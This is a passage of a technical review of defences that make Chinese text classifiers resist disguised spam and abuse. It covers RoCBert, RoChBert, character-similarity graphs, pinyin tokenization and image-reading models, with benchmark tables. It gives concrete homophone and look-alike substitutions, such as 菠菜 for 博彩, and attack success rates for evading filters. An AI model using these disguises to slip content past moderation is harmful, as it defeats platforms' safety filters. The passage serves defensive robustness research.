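Suppose a sentence has a similarity of 0.80 to its own altered version and 0.75 to the altered version of another sentence. At a temperature of 0.01, the gap of 0.05 favours the right match by a factor of e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. At a temperature of 1, the factor would be only 1.05. The published command uses batches of 384. If all 383 wrong candidates had a similarity of 0.75, the right one would still get a probability of only 148/(148 + 383), or 28%. A gap of 0.10 would raise this to 98%. Training therefore keeps widening the gap until each altered sentence is clearly closer to its original than to anything else in the batch, after which the training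 signal weakens.

This vector is the summary vector C, which a classifier reads after fine-tuning. If the two versions of a gambling advertisement have nearly the same C, a classifier that recognises one will usually recognise the other. The loss doesn't depend on how the encoder makes the vectors similar. The encoder may rely on the shared pinyin or memorise that 菠菜 can stand for 博彩.

The objective treats every altered sentence as equivalent to its original, but some of the generator's alterations can change the meaning. Deleting 不 ("not") from 不好 ("not good") leaves 好 ("good"), and training would still pull the representations of the two sentences together. The other sentences in the batch do little to correct this, because most are about something else and the encoder can tell them apart without representing such details.

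Predicting hidden characters counteracts this, because the encoder must represent fine differences in meaning to predict whether 好 or 坏 ("bad") belongs in a gap. RoCBert keeps this task from BERT and adds its loss to the contrastive one. In Su and colleagues' small-scale comparison, the combination withstood attacks better than either objective alone.

Developers who want to continue the pretraining should check the code they use, because MindNLP's version has an error in the contrastive loss. It computes each vector's length instead of rescaling the vector to length 1, then multiplies these lengths together as if the product measured similarity. As a result, every sentence matches best with whichever altered sentence has the longest vector. The error doesn't affect fine-tuning, which leaves out the contrastive loss. Su and colleagues published separate code for their original training, so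 the error isn't evidence of a mistake there.

### What the pretraining costs

MindNLP's code runs the encoder three times for each sentence, once with some characters hidden, once on the complete text and once on the altered version. BERT's prediction of hidden characters needs only the first run. With equally long texts and the same number of steps, the contrastive objective therefore roughly triples the computation, not counting the image network and the generator.

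The example command that Su and colleagues published trains the model on a much larger scale than ordinary fine-tuning. It goes through the training data 500 times and combines seven batches of 384 sentences for each adjustment of the model's weights, or 2,688 sentences in total.

The developers pretrain the encoder once, and everyone else can download it and fine-tune it on ordinary labelled examples. This helps a company with dozens of different filters, because every filter benefits from the same pretraining. It is less convenient when spammers invent a new type of disguise. The developers can then resume the resource-intensive pretraining with an extra rule in the generator, or use adversarial training for each filter instead.

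### Results under three attacks

Su and colleagues compared RoCBert with five other encoders of the same size on five tasks. They fine-tuned all the models on unaltered text, then tested them with three attacks that changed at most 20% of each text. TextFooler, originally an attack on English classifiers, replaces influential words with synonyms. Argot generates altered Chinese that people can still read. The third attack is labelled ADV in the results. RoCBert's pretraining included many of the same kinds of change, so the attacks may not have been entirely new to it.

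The table shows the accuracy in per cent of the standard-size RoCBert and, below it in each case, of the competitor that Su and colleagues identify as best on unaltered text. ERNIE-Gram is an encoder from the technology company Baidu.

| Task | Model | Unaltered | ADV | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative reviews (ChnSentiCorp) | RoCBert | 91.45 | 81.62 | 83.11 | 68.40 |
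| | MacBERT | 91.33 | 59.72 | 63.18 | 44.34 |
| Short news in 15 classes (TNEWS) | RoCBert | 58.64 | 57.14 | 52.05 | 52.21 |
| | ChineseBERT | 57.65 | 55.74 | 51.01 | 50.27 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (AFQMC) | RoCBert | 75.48 | 74.11 | 62.95 | 62.16 |
| | ERNIE-Gram | 75.42 | 71.07 | 56.81 | 50.34 |
| Whether keywords fit a scientific abstract (CSL) | RoCBert | 83.83 | 82.56 | 69.29 | 63.07 |
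| | ERNIE-Gram | 82.70 | 79.53 | 63.54 | 53.66 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (CMNLI) | RoCBert | 81.27 | 74.14 | 59.95 | 55.17 |
| | ERNIE-Gram | 82.22 | 68.83 | 50.77 | 44.69 |

The difference is largest on the reviews. RoCBert and MacBERT score almost the same on unaltered text, but under Argot RoCBert loses 23 points and MacBERT loses 47. MacBERT ends up below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common labels. This is possible because an attacker looks for changes that turn a right answer into a wrong one.

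If the attacks skipped texts that the model already misclassified, these figures imply that Argot's success rate was 25% against RoCBert and 51% against MacBERT. TextFooler's rates were 9% and 31%. RoCBert is thus much harder to mislead. On toxic messages that real users had disguised, however, its accuracy was only about one point above the best competitor's after Su and colleagues fine-tuned every model on that task.

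On TNEWS, RoCBert leads ChineseBERT by just one to two points under each attack. Most of the gap there is between these two models and the rest. Scores under Argot show how unusual this is:

| Task | Best encoder without sound and shape | ChineseBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | 41.94 | 50.27 | 52.21 |
| AFQMC | 51.24 | 52.41 | 62.16 |
| CSL | 53.66 | 53.79 | 63.07 |
| CMNLI | 45.52 | 47.15 | 55.17 |

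Su and colleagues write that ChineseBERT comes second under various attacks and take this as confirmation that sound and shape are important. The TNEWS results support this, but on the other three tasks ChineseBERT is at most 1.6 points ahead of the best ordinary encoder. On CSL it is behind two ordinary encoders under ADV and three under TextFooler. RoCBert is eight to ten points ahead of ChineseBERT on these three tasks. This pattern fits the view that sound and shape are not much use without altered training text, although the two models also differ in their pretraining text and architecture.

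A larger model is no substitute for pretraining on altered text. The large ERNIE-Gram scores 70.92% on AFQMC under ADV, slightly less than the standard-size version, and 61.85% on CSL under TextFooler, compared with 63.54% for the standard-size version. The standard-size RoCBert beats the large competitor listed by Su and colleagues on all four tasks in the second table, under every attack.

RoCBert gains this robustness with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Among the standard-size models, it has the best clean accuracy on four of the five tasks, though its lead is about a tenth of a point or less on two of them. On the fifth, CMNLI, it trails ERNIE-Gram by nearly a point. Training on meaning-changing alterations could have blurred fine distinctions, and the damage should show on CMNLI, since a single "not" can decide whether one sentence follows from another. But the large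 versions of the two models score almost the same on this task, at 82.38% and 82.36%, so any such damage is small.

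## The case for adding similarity knowledge during fine-tuning: TextShield, AdvGraph and RoChBert

RoCBert is a new encoder, so a platform that already runs a fine-tuned BERT has to replace that model and fine-tune RoCBert for every filter. Another group of researchers, many at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, prefers to keep the existing model. They work out in advance which characters sound or look alike, and add this knowledge while training the model for its task.

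Their fullest proposal is RoChBert, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, which gains its robustness during fine-tuning. The similarly named RoCBert, from WeChat AI, gains it during pretraining.

One reason Zhang and colleagues give for this is that ChineseBERT needs pretraining from scratch and, they say, runs slowly. They also argue that RoCBert's robustness "may not be maintained in the downstream tasks". Fine-tuning usually updates the encoder's weights on unaltered text, so it could undo some of what the encoder learned from altered text.

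### Three embeddings for small classifiers: TextShield

The approach started with models much smaller than BERT. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) added information about each character's sound and shape to two kinds of classifier, TextCNN and BiLSTM. It represents each character with three vectors of 128 numbers.

The meaning vector comes from skip-gram, which trains each character's vector to predict the characters next to it. For the sound vector, the program converts the text to pinyin and applies skip-gram to the syllables. Characters with the same syllable therefore share one sound vector, whereas ChineseBERT builds its pinyin embedding from letters and a tone. Li and colleagues' examples have no tone marks, and if the program leaves tones out, 博彩 ("gambling") and 菠菜 ("spinach") have identical sound vectors. The shape vector comes from a small convolutional network that processes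 a picture of the character and trains along with the classifier.

Li and colleagues tried two kinds of fusion. Early fusion joins the three vectors at the input, roughly as ChineseBERT does. Intermediate fusion first passes meaning, shape and sound through separate networks F<sub>s</sub>, F<sub>g</sub> and F<sub>p</sub>, and joins only their outputs:

V = [F<sub>s</sub>(meaning); F<sub>g</sub>(shape); F<sub>p</sub>(sound)].

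With toneless pinyin, swapping 博彩 for 菠菜 doesn't change the output of F<sub>p</sub>, because that network receives only syllables. Homophone swaps therefore leave one of the final layer's three inputs unchanged, though the layer may give more weight to the other two.

A translation network trained on pairs of altered and original texts also tries to restore the original wording before classification. The table shows the results for TextCNN as an abuse detector, in per cent. The middle column covers abusive texts that real users disguised with up to three changes.

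| Version | Accuracy, unaltered text | Accuracy, users' disguised texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TextCNN | 88 | 48.0 | 86.0 |
| Early fusion | 85 | 76.0 | 68.7 |
| Intermediate fusion | 87 | 73.2 | 62.2 |
| Intermediate fusion and correction | 88 | 92.0 | 21.9 |

All the disguised texts were abusive, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100% on them. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed nearly constant, which rules out indiscriminate flagging as the reason for the improvement. The embeddings alone helped a good deal with real disguises, although the automatic attack still succeeded more than half the time. *PHISH in MESH* (2025), which presents a defence for Korean, similarly reports good detection from added phonetic features without phonetically altered training text.

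The attack on TextShield could also insert characters, split them or spell them in pinyin, and pinyin spellings remained particularly effective. Li and colleagues explain that their classifiers process one character at a time, and a word has several times as many characters in pinyin as in Chinese. The model therefore receives "bo" as "b" and "o", not as the syllable it has learned for 博.

Li and colleagues advertise TextShield as applicable to any Chinese classifier without retraining, but its embeddings change the classifier's input, so the classifier must be retrained to use them. The correction step, which runs before the classifier, could work without retraining. In their experiments, they trained all the models from scratch.

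### Maps of similar characters: StoneSkipping and AdvGraph

TextShield's image network has to learn during training which characters look alike. A character graph records similarity directly, with a node for every character and an edge between any two that sound or look similar.

In *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a graph of this kind with 25,949 characters and 7.7 million relations. About 1.5 million relations reflect pronunciation. The others reflect stroke order or Zhengma, a typing system that encodes a character's components. On average, a character has 297 possible variants.

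Spammers use only a fraction of these, because readers have to recognise the word. StoneSkipping therefore takes random walks through the graph, moving from character to character along the edges, and learns groups of characters that often occur together on these walks. A character's graph vector G combines a vector of its own with a weighted mix of vectors for its groups. The model blends G with an ordinary text vector T:

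N = P ⊙ T + (1 − P) ⊙ G.

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and P is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from G and T. Usage dominates where P is close to 1, and similarity dominates where it is close to 0. P depends only on the character, so later layers have to add the context, as in ChineseBERT.

Jiang and colleagues tested the model on text messages and product reviews, with altered characters only in the test data.

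| Character vectors | Accuracy on text messages, % | Accuracy on reviews, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text vectors (skip-gram) | 80.7 | 69.3 |
| StoneSkipping, graph only | 83.9 | 81.2 |
| StoneSkipping, graph and text | 85.1 | 85.4 |

This is good evidence that a graph can partly replace altered training examples in small models. The comparison didn't include BERT, so it doesn't show how much a graph adds to a large pretrained encoder.

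AdvGraph, introduced in *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (2021), covers only 3,000 common characters. It links two characters by sound if their pinyin is the same or becomes the same when one letter is removed, as with "zhong" and "zong". For shape, it links each character to the ten whose images are closest, as measured by an image network.

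AdvGraph's developers trained that network on 10,000 hand-labelled triplets, each with a character x, a similar character x⁺ and a dissimilar one x⁻. If h(x) is the network's vector for the picture of x, the loss is

max(0, ‖h(x) − h(x⁺)‖² − ‖h(x) − h(x⁻)‖² + α).

It falls to zero once the dissimilar character is further away than the similar one by at least the margin α.

A method called node2vec then turns the graph into vectors. It takes random walks and trains the vector f(x) of each character to predict the characters N(x) that occur near it on those walks, by maximising

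Σ<sub>x</sub> Σ<sub>y∈N(x)</sub> log p(y | f(x)).

Characters that share many neighbours end up with similar vectors, even if no edge joins them. For example, spammers often write 崴 for 微 (wēi, "tiny"), but AdvGraph has no edge between the two, perhaps because 崴 is usually read wǎi and the pinyin rule misses its rarer reading, wēi. A walk could still go from 微 to 威 (wēi) by sound, then to 崴 by shape, since 崴 is 威 with a mountain (山) on top.

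AdvGraph also used TextCNN and BiLSTM, with separate networks for the text and graph vectors. On 1,000 spam advertisements that users had disguised, it raised TextCNN's accuracy from 63.0% to 91.6%, compared with 75.8% when a spelling corrector was used first. An automatic attack on spam detection succeeded in 42.1% of cases instead of 76.9%. Accuracy on unaltered spam data stayed at 92.8%.

### Why 微 and 薇 defeat an image network

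Jinfeng Li is first author of TextShield and joint first author of RoChBert, which applies AdvGraph's graph to BERT. Zhang and colleagues first had to repair the graph for RoChBert, because AdvGraph's image network placed 微 closer to 徵 than to 薇. The grass component at the top of 薇 pushes the other strokes down.

Stroke codes don't have this problem. They list a character's strokes in writing order, with 1 for a horizontal stroke, 2 for a vertical one, 3 for one falling to the left, 4 for a dot or one falling to the right, and 5 for a bent one. A component added on top puts new digits at the start of the code but leaves the rest unchanged.

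| Character | Stroke code | Longest run shared with 微 |
|---|---|---|
| 微 | 3322521353134 | – |
| 薇 | 1223322521353134 | 13 strokes |
| 徵 | 332252111213134 | 7 strokes |

By this measure 薇 is clearly the better match. But stroke codes ignore layout, so 叶 ("leaf") and 甲 ("shell") have the same code, 25112, even though 叶 has two parts side by side and 甲 is a single block. RoChBert's similarity score therefore combines the longest shared run with the distance between the pictures.

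Zhang and colleagues collected candidate pairs from AdvGraph, StoneSkipping and the Argot attack, and kept those that scored above a threshold. Their graph has 7,707 characters and 109,706 edges, or about 28 neighbours per character. They count 32,894 edges for similar sound and 81,108 for similar shape. The two counts add up to 4,296 more than the total, presumably because pairs such as 微 and 薇 are similar in both ways.

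### How RoChBert combines the graph with BERT

RoChBert also uses node2vec, so each character has a single vector for its place in the graph instead of separate pinyin and glyph embeddings. Zhang and colleagues freeze these vectors during fine-tuning. If the vectors for 博 and 菠 start out close together, training on gambling advertisements and recipes can't move them apart.

For a text x of *l* characters, the calculation has four steps:

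1. BERT processes the text as usual. RoChBert takes the output of its last layer, H<sub>1</sub>, which has 768 numbers for each character in the standard size.
2. A lookup gives the frozen graph vectors of the same characters, H<sub>2</sub>.
3. A transformer layer T<sub>1</sub>, the same type of layer that BERT uses, lets the graph vectors exchange information. RoChBert joins the results into one long list, and a linear layer reduces this to 768 numbers: H<sub>3</sub> = WᵀT<sub>1</sub>(H<sub>2</sub>) + b.
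4. RoChBert attaches a copy of H<sub>3</sub> to BERT's output at every position. A second transformer layer T<sub>2</sub> fuses the two, and a classifier makes its decision from the result: H<sub>4</sub> = T<sub>2</sub>([H<sub>1</sub>; copies of H<sub>3</sub>]).

H<sub>3</sub> summarises the sound and shape of the whole text, so the position of 菠 receives the same summary as every other position, not the graph vector of 菠. Zhang and colleagues chose this because the graph lacks some characters and all letters, digits and punctuation marks. Attaching individual vectors would leave gaps at those positions. The graph still provides no information about a pinyin spelling such as "bocai".

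RoChBert also fuses sound and shape information much later than ChineseBERT and RoCBert, where most layers can use it to interpret the context. In RoChBert, all of BERT's layers process 菠菜 as spinach unless fine-tuning teaches them otherwise, and only the last transformer layer can correct the result. Late fusion does allow the graph to be attached to almost any BERT-type encoder, and Zhang and colleagues tested it with four.

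### Half-altered texts as training examples

RoChBert also trains on altered text, which it obtains by attacking the model it is meant to protect. Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the final text of each successful attack, but RoChBert also keeps the intermediate versions.

Suppose an attack on the gambling advertisement first replaces 博彩 with 菠菜. The model still classifies the text as "gambling", but with less confidence. The attack then replaces 微 with 薇, and the classification changes to "harmless". RoChBert adds both altered versions to the training data with the label "gambling". If the attack never succeeds, or has to alter too much of the text, RoChBert discards all the altered versions. It stops attacking once the altered texts outnumber the originals, and then adds the originals, so the training set roughly doubles.

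Zhang and colleagues took the idea from curriculum learning, in which a model trains on easy examples before hard ones. Their algorithm provides examples of varying difficulty but doesn't put them in order.

On the hotel and product reviews of ChnSentiCorp, RoChBert required attacks on between 1,588 and 2,438 training texts, depending on the attack method, while ordinary adversarial training required attacks on all 9,600. With TextBugger, RoChBert used 1,653 texts, so each yielded about six altered versions on average. The model protected by RoChBert was also harder to attack than one with ordinary adversarial training in five of six comparisons.

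These figures are numbers of texts. Zhang and colleagues report no timings for training or use, so their complaint about ChineseBERT's speed is hard to assess. RoChBert also looks up a vector for every character, and it adds two transformer layers to the model. The altered texts come from attacks on a particular classifier, so each filter needs its own set.

### Does accuracy on unaltered text suffer?

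Zhang and colleagues say RoChBert improves robustness without reducing accuracy on unaltered text. The table shows the standard BERT's accuracy on this text, in per cent. The ranges cover versions trained with three attacks.

| Task | BERT | BERT with RoChBert |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel and product reviews (ChnSentiCorp) | 95.33 | 95.58–95.92 |
| Film reviews (DMSC) | 93.02 | 92.70–93.05 |
| News in five classes (THUCNews) | 98.07 | 97.87–98.13 |
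| Whether one sentence follows from another (OCNLI) | 71.57 | 67.34–70.25 |

The claim holds on the first three tasks, where the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Half a point on ChnSentiCorp, for example, is six of 1,200 test texts. With the other three encoders, accuracy on these tasks never falls by much more than a point.

The claim does not hold on OCNLI, where accuracy dropped from 71.57% to 67.34%. That is about 125 more errors on 2,950 sentence pairs, too many to put down to chance. All four encoders lost between 2.2 and 4.2 points when trained with TextBugger or PWWS, another attack that targets influential words. These figures come from attacks on the first sentence of each pair. Attacks on the second sentence mostly caused smaller drops, but the standard BERT still lost about three points with either attack. ChineseBERT scored 73.20% without such training.

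The training examples may explain the loss. For OCNLI, TextBugger and PWWS could alter up to 30% of a sentence, or about seven characters in a first sentence of average length (24 characters). RoChBert still keeps the original label. A negative film review usually remains negative after such changes, but a few wrong characters can destroy the exact relation between two sentences. Random swaps, which could alter only 10% of a sentence, lowered the standard BERT's score by 1.3 points and slightly improved two of the other encoders.

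RoChBert therefore keeps its accuracy on tasks where the topic or tone of a text decides the label, such as detecting spam and abuse. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report large reductions in attack success and an accuracy of 93.30%, but all of these figures come from one combination of encoder, task and attack, on film reviews.

### Is fine-tuning enough?

The argument that robustness fades has some general support. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten pairs of classifiers, each made up of a model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model was less robust in all eight pairs with BERT's architecture, by 16.84% on average, but more robust in the two pairs with Electra's.

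However, RoCBert still did far better than ordinary encoders when Su and colleagues fine-tuned it on unaltered text before every attack. A later study, *Enhance Robustness of Language Models Against Variation Attack through Graph Integration* (2024), found a less consistent advantage. Xiong, Qing and colleagues fine-tuned RoCBert and BERT-wwm, an ordinary Chinese BERT, to classify short news. RoCBert lost 1.3 points and BERT-wwm 3.4 under swaps taken from a character graph, but both lost 4.4 under Argot. Neither study tracked RoCBert during fine-tuning, so the Argot result could mean that its robustness faded or that it was weak against Argot from the start.

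Xiong and colleagues, also mostly at Alibaba, tested whether a graph works without new pretraining. Their method, CHANGE, finds characters to which BERT assigns a low probability in context and looks up their possible originals in a graph. If it flags 薇, for example, it appends 微 to the text with a marker for "similar sound". It also restricts the encoder's layers so that 微 exchanges information only with 薇 and doesn't disturb the rest of the sentence. The table shows F1 scores for BERT-wwm on short news.

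| Version | Unaltered | Swaps from the graph | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-wwm | 54.04 | 50.68 | 49.63 |
| With the graph, fine-tuning only | 54.47 | 51.84 | 50.94 |
| With the graph and extra pretraining | 54.28 | 53.91 | 52.87 |

Adding the graph in fine-tuning recovers just over a point. Extra pretraining, which trains the encoder to find altered characters and restore the originals, adds about two more. Xiong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone is insufficient because its objective doesn't train the model to choose the right original from those suggested. This weakens the case for fine-tuning alone but doesn't refute RoChBert, which also trains on altered texts during fine-tuning. Only ten hours of extra pretraining on 12 GB of text was enough for a strong improvement, so a company could add it to an existing encoder without starting from scratch.

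Others have used character graphs without training. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a homophone graph with a list of toxic words, and compares each stretch of text with the listed words character by character. If 博彩 were on the list, 菠菜 would match it. Matching by sound alone produces many false alarms. For example, 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") matches 杠精 (gàngjīng, "troll") because the graph treats final "n" and "ng" as similar. On one test set, fewer than 10% of the proposed corrections were right.

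A pretrained language model therefore checks each match. In the BERT version, the program hides each character of a word in turn and averages the log-probabilities that BERT gives the hidden characters:

score(w) = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(w<sub>i</sub> | the rest of the text),

where N is the number of characters in the word. If the toxic word scores higher than the word in the text, the program replaces it. A version with a larger language model compares the probabilities of the complete sentences instead. With that version, 90% of the corrections were right, and the program still found and restored 64% of the disguised characters. Its F1 score for restoring whole sentences was 70.0, compared with 16.0 for GPT-4o and 20.2 for DeepSeek-V3, two large models from 2024.

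The graph is also easy to replace. When Ma and colleagues swapped in one for look-alikes and changed nothing else, the program handled 94.9% of sentences correctly, compared with 67.9% for a spelling corrector based on a language model. But the program can only restore words on its list, and it doesn't handle split characters or emoji.

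## The case against separate pinyin and glyph embeddings

ChineseBERT, RoCBert and RoChBert all keep the token embedding, so 微 and its disguise 薇 still enter the model as different characters, however similar their added vectors are. A classifier may rely on that difference. The extra embeddings also require picture files, pronunciation tables or graphs, and special code to combine them.

Simpler methods may achieve the same robustness. Developers can tokenize text so that homophones become the same input, give the model an image of the text, or train an ordinary model on altered examples.

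### Spelling out characters before tokenization

Si and colleagues replace each character with a code before the text reaches the model. This is sub-character tokenization. The code can be the character's pinyin, its strokes or the keys that produce it in a shape-based typing system such as Wubi. A separator, #, marks where each character ends. With tones written as numbers, 微信 (WeChat) becomes

wei1#xin4#

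A segmentation program then builds a vocabulary of 22,675 tokens from sequences that recur in a large body of encoded text. A token can be part of a syllable, a whole character or a common word. The rest of the model is an ordinary BERT, with no extra layers or parameters.

In the standard version, each character's code also contains an index number that distinguishes it from its homophones, so 微 and 薇 have different codes. Only the NoIndex version leaves this number out, which gives homophones the same code. 微信 and the disguised 薇信 then have the same tokens, vectors and classification.

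With NoIndex, a homophone swap produces a shift Δe of exactly zero, whatever the model has learned. An attacker therefore gains nothing by searching for the most damaging homophone, and the developers need no altered training text. This is a stronger result than ChineseBERT can offer, because the same swap still changes ChineseBERT's fused vector.

However, the codes include tones, so the guarantee covers only one of the three swaps in the gambling advertisement:

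| Swap | Original code | New code | Identical to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 微 → 薇 | wei1# | wei1# | yes |
| 博 → 菠 | bo2# | bo1# | no |
| 彩 → 菜 | cai3# | cai4# | no |

The model still receives 菠菜 as "spinach" rather than as 博彩 ("gambling"). If both words are common enough to have their own tokens, the input loses even the letters they share. Dropping the tones would make the two words identical, but it would also cut the number of distinct codes by about two thirds.

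Merging homophones also removes distinctions that honest writers need. 治癌 ("to treat cancer") and 致癌 ("to cause cancer") are both pronounced zhì'ái, and 他 ("he") and 她 ("she") are both tā. The model has to infer the right meaning from the surrounding words, as a listener does. People seldom type 薇信 innocently, so it is a useful warning sign, but with NoIndex the model can't detect that anyone has altered the word.

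### How much merging homophones costs

Si and colleagues pretrained six-layer BERT models on the same 2.3 GB of encyclopaedia text, changing only the tokenizer. After fine-tuning the models on unaltered text, they replaced a random share of the characters in the test data with homophones. The table shows accuracy in per cent on TNEWS, where the task is to sort short news texts into 15 classes.

| Tokenizer | Unaltered | 15% replaced | 30% replaced | 37.5% replaced |
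|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per character | 64.10 | 58.96 | 38.33 | 25.20 |
| Pinyin with index | 63.68 | 56.67 | 30.71 | 27.53 |
| Pinyin without index (NoIndex) | 63.28 | 63.28 | 63.28 | 63.28 |

The bottom row is constant by design, but the experiment also shows that merging homophones lowers scores only slightly on unaltered text. Compared with using one token per character, NoIndex scored 0.8 points lower on this task and 0.5 lower on OCNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 0.5 higher on a reading-comprehension test.

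Encoding pinyin isn't enough to protect a model against replaced characters. The indexed version's codes contain the pinyin of every character, yet with 30% of the characters replaced, it scored almost eight points below the model with one token per character. This is probably because common characters have their own tokens, so two homophones can have unrelated tokens. A swap can also break up a token that covers a whole word.

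The indexed pinyin model did only slightly better than the character model on a test with real errors. Three people with different accents read out each question from AFQMC, a question-matching test, and speech-recognition software got about 30% of the characters wrong when transcribing the recordings. On pairs of questions with the same meaning, the indexed pinyin model scored 45.2% and the character model 44.1%. This comparison didn't include NoIndex, and errors caused by accents are often not exact homophones.

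Shape codes offer no comparable guarantee, because very few characters share the same code. The stroke codes of 微 and 薇 overlap but differ, so the segmentation program may give each character its own token. Si and colleagues did not test look-alike substitutions.

A control experiment by Si and colleagues weakens Sun and colleagues' argument that sound and shape help a model understand ordinary text. They gave each character a random five-digit number instead of its pinyin. Average accuracy over seven tasks was 69.95%, compared with 70.16% for pinyin and 69.33% for strokes, so random codes worked about as well on unaltered text as codes based on sound or shape. However, the experiment tested codes that the tokenizer splits into pieces, and a separate embedding might use the same information better.

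### Reading text as a picture

A model that receives text as an image does not need character IDs. GlyphCRM took this approach in 2021. More recent work uses vision-language models, which accept images and text and have already learned to read written words in images.

In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) built SeeTok on such models, mainly a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. A program prints the text as an image in a 7-pixel font, and the model's image network processes the image in squares of 14 × 14 pixels. The model merges the results from each group of four neighbouring squares into one vector, which replaces a token embedding. Xing and colleagues trained small additional layers on 658,000 examples so that the model would follow printed instructions as well as typed ones.

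Character-image embeddings are appealing as a defence against look-alike substitution because replacing 微 with 薇 changes only some of the pixels, while a lookup table may return an unrelated vector.

Xing and colleagues tested this kind of robustness only in English. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and shuffled, inserted or deleted letters, replaced letters with accented look-alikes such as "ê" for "e", and altered whole words. Accuracy fell less when the model processed text as images than when it processed text as tokens. But accuracy on unaltered questions was also lower with images, at 52.5% compared with 61.9% with tokens. The larger drop with tokens therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the token-based model got fewer altered questions right.

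SeeTok's only Chinese test was translating unaltered text into English. It scored higher on COMET-22, a measure of translation quality, than the token-based model with the same fine-tuning set-up (68.9 versus 58.1).

A 7-pixel font may be too small for Chinese. Each character has about 7 × 7 = 49 pixels, compared with 576 in each of ChineseBERT's images. If Xing and colleagues used the same font size for Chinese, the 16 strokes of 薇 would blur together. That might make 薇 harder to distinguish from 微, which would help against this disguise, but it would also blur the differences between characters in ordinary text.

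An image of a character also doesn't include its pronunciation. 博 and 菠 look quite different, so a model that takes images as input can connect them only if it has learned from another source that they sound alike.

### Do image-reading models undo the disguise?

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested altered Chinese to find out whether vision-language models transcribe text faithfully or silently correct it. Silent correction is a fault when a model is copying a legal document, but it would help a content filter by turning 薇 back into 微.

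Researchers made two altered versions of 500 Chinese texts, replacing about 5% of the characters with look-alikes in one and with random common characters in the other. They printed each text as a one-page document and had 14 systems transcribe it. The altered text was the correct answer, so restoring an original character counted as an error. The table shows how many percentage points the alterations added to the character error rate of six systems.

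| System | Type | Look-alikes | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general vision-language model | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Tesseract | traditional text recognition | +0.32 | +0.70 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general vision-language model | +0.57 | +0.37 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | vision-language model for transcription | +2.30 | +3.46 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general vision-language model | +2.32 | +2.26 |
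| Gemma4-E2B | general vision-language model | +7.93 | +8.63 |

A system that restored every look-alike and made no other new errors would add about five points. Eight of the 14 systems added less than one point, so they probably restored fewer than one in five look-alikes. Gemma4-E2B added almost eight, so it must also have made other new errors.

Look-alike characters didn't cause more errors than random ones overall. Seven systems did worse with look-alikes, and seven did worse with random characters. If the systems were mistaking 薇 for 微 because they look similar, look-alikes should have caused more errors.

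Lee and colleagues counted silent corrections directly only in English. They compared all the systems on words with shuffled letters. InternVL3.5-4B got 10.4% of these words wrong, and 46% of those errors restored the original word. It therefore restored about 5% of the shuffled words, the highest rate implied by the figures in this comparison. In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read out one highlighted word per document. It restored 4.9% of the words with shuffled letters, 6.0% of those with look-alike letters and none of those with random letters. The researchers conclude that general vision-language models are the least faithful type in all three languages they tested. That doesn't fit the Chinese results, where Qwen3-VL-4B added no errors.

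Reading text as an image evidently doesn't automatically undo look-alike substitutions. A model could still transcribe 薇 faithfully but interpret it as 微 when judging the message, and a transcription test can't detect this. The study also didn't include homophones.

### Training an ordinary model on altered text

The third alternative leaves both the input and the model unchanged. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, used it to detect offensive comments about race, gender and region. They started from COLD, an existing set of about 37,000 labelled Chinese comments, and built an altered set of 10,000 sentences called HED-COLD in four steps:

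1. They selected 10,000 sentences from COLD, 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing.
2. They built a dictionary of replacements from Google's Chinese typing software, taking up to three suggestions for each character or word. Most of the replacements they describe are similar in sound, but they also used Wubi, which is based on shape.
3. They swapped words using the dictionary and rearranged some sentences. For example, 废物 (fèiwù, "good-for-nothing") became 飞舞 (fēiwǔ, "to flutter").
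4. They compared each altered sentence with its original using Sentence-BERT, an encoder for measuring similarity of meaning, and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.6. In a sample of the remaining pairs, people judged that about 96% had kept their meaning and tone.

The training data consisted of 25,726 original comments and the 7,000 altered ones. The method is supervised fine-tuning, although Wu and colleagues call it "homophone-aware pretraining", and each altered sentence has the same label as its original. This is close to ordinary adversarial training, except that the alterations come from a dictionary rather than from attacks on the model. The table shows F1 scores averaged over five training runs.

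| Model | Unaltered test, original training | Unaltered test, with altered examples | Altered test, original training | Altered test, with altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.785 | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.804 |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 0.796 | 0.792 | 0.776 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.641 | 0.829 | 0.618 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.679 | 0.848 | 0.653 | 0.876 |

Every model improved on altered text, and none lost more than 0.004 on unaltered text. The models that Wu and colleagues tested on ToxiCloakCN, a separate set of disguised toxic comments, also improved. This is a good result for a method that needs no new architecture and only 7,000 extra sentences.

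The large gains for the two Qwen language models are misleading, however, because their starting scores were so low. After training on the original comments alone, Qwen2.5-3B flagged almost everything. It found 96% of the offensive comments in the unaltered test, but fewer than half of the comments it flagged were offensive. Qwen2.5-7B also scored well below the much smaller BERT. Adding altered examples to the training data raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.169 on unaltered text and by 0.223 on altered text. The difference of 0.054 is a better estimate of how much it improved specifically against disguises. For BERT, the same calculation gives 0.025.

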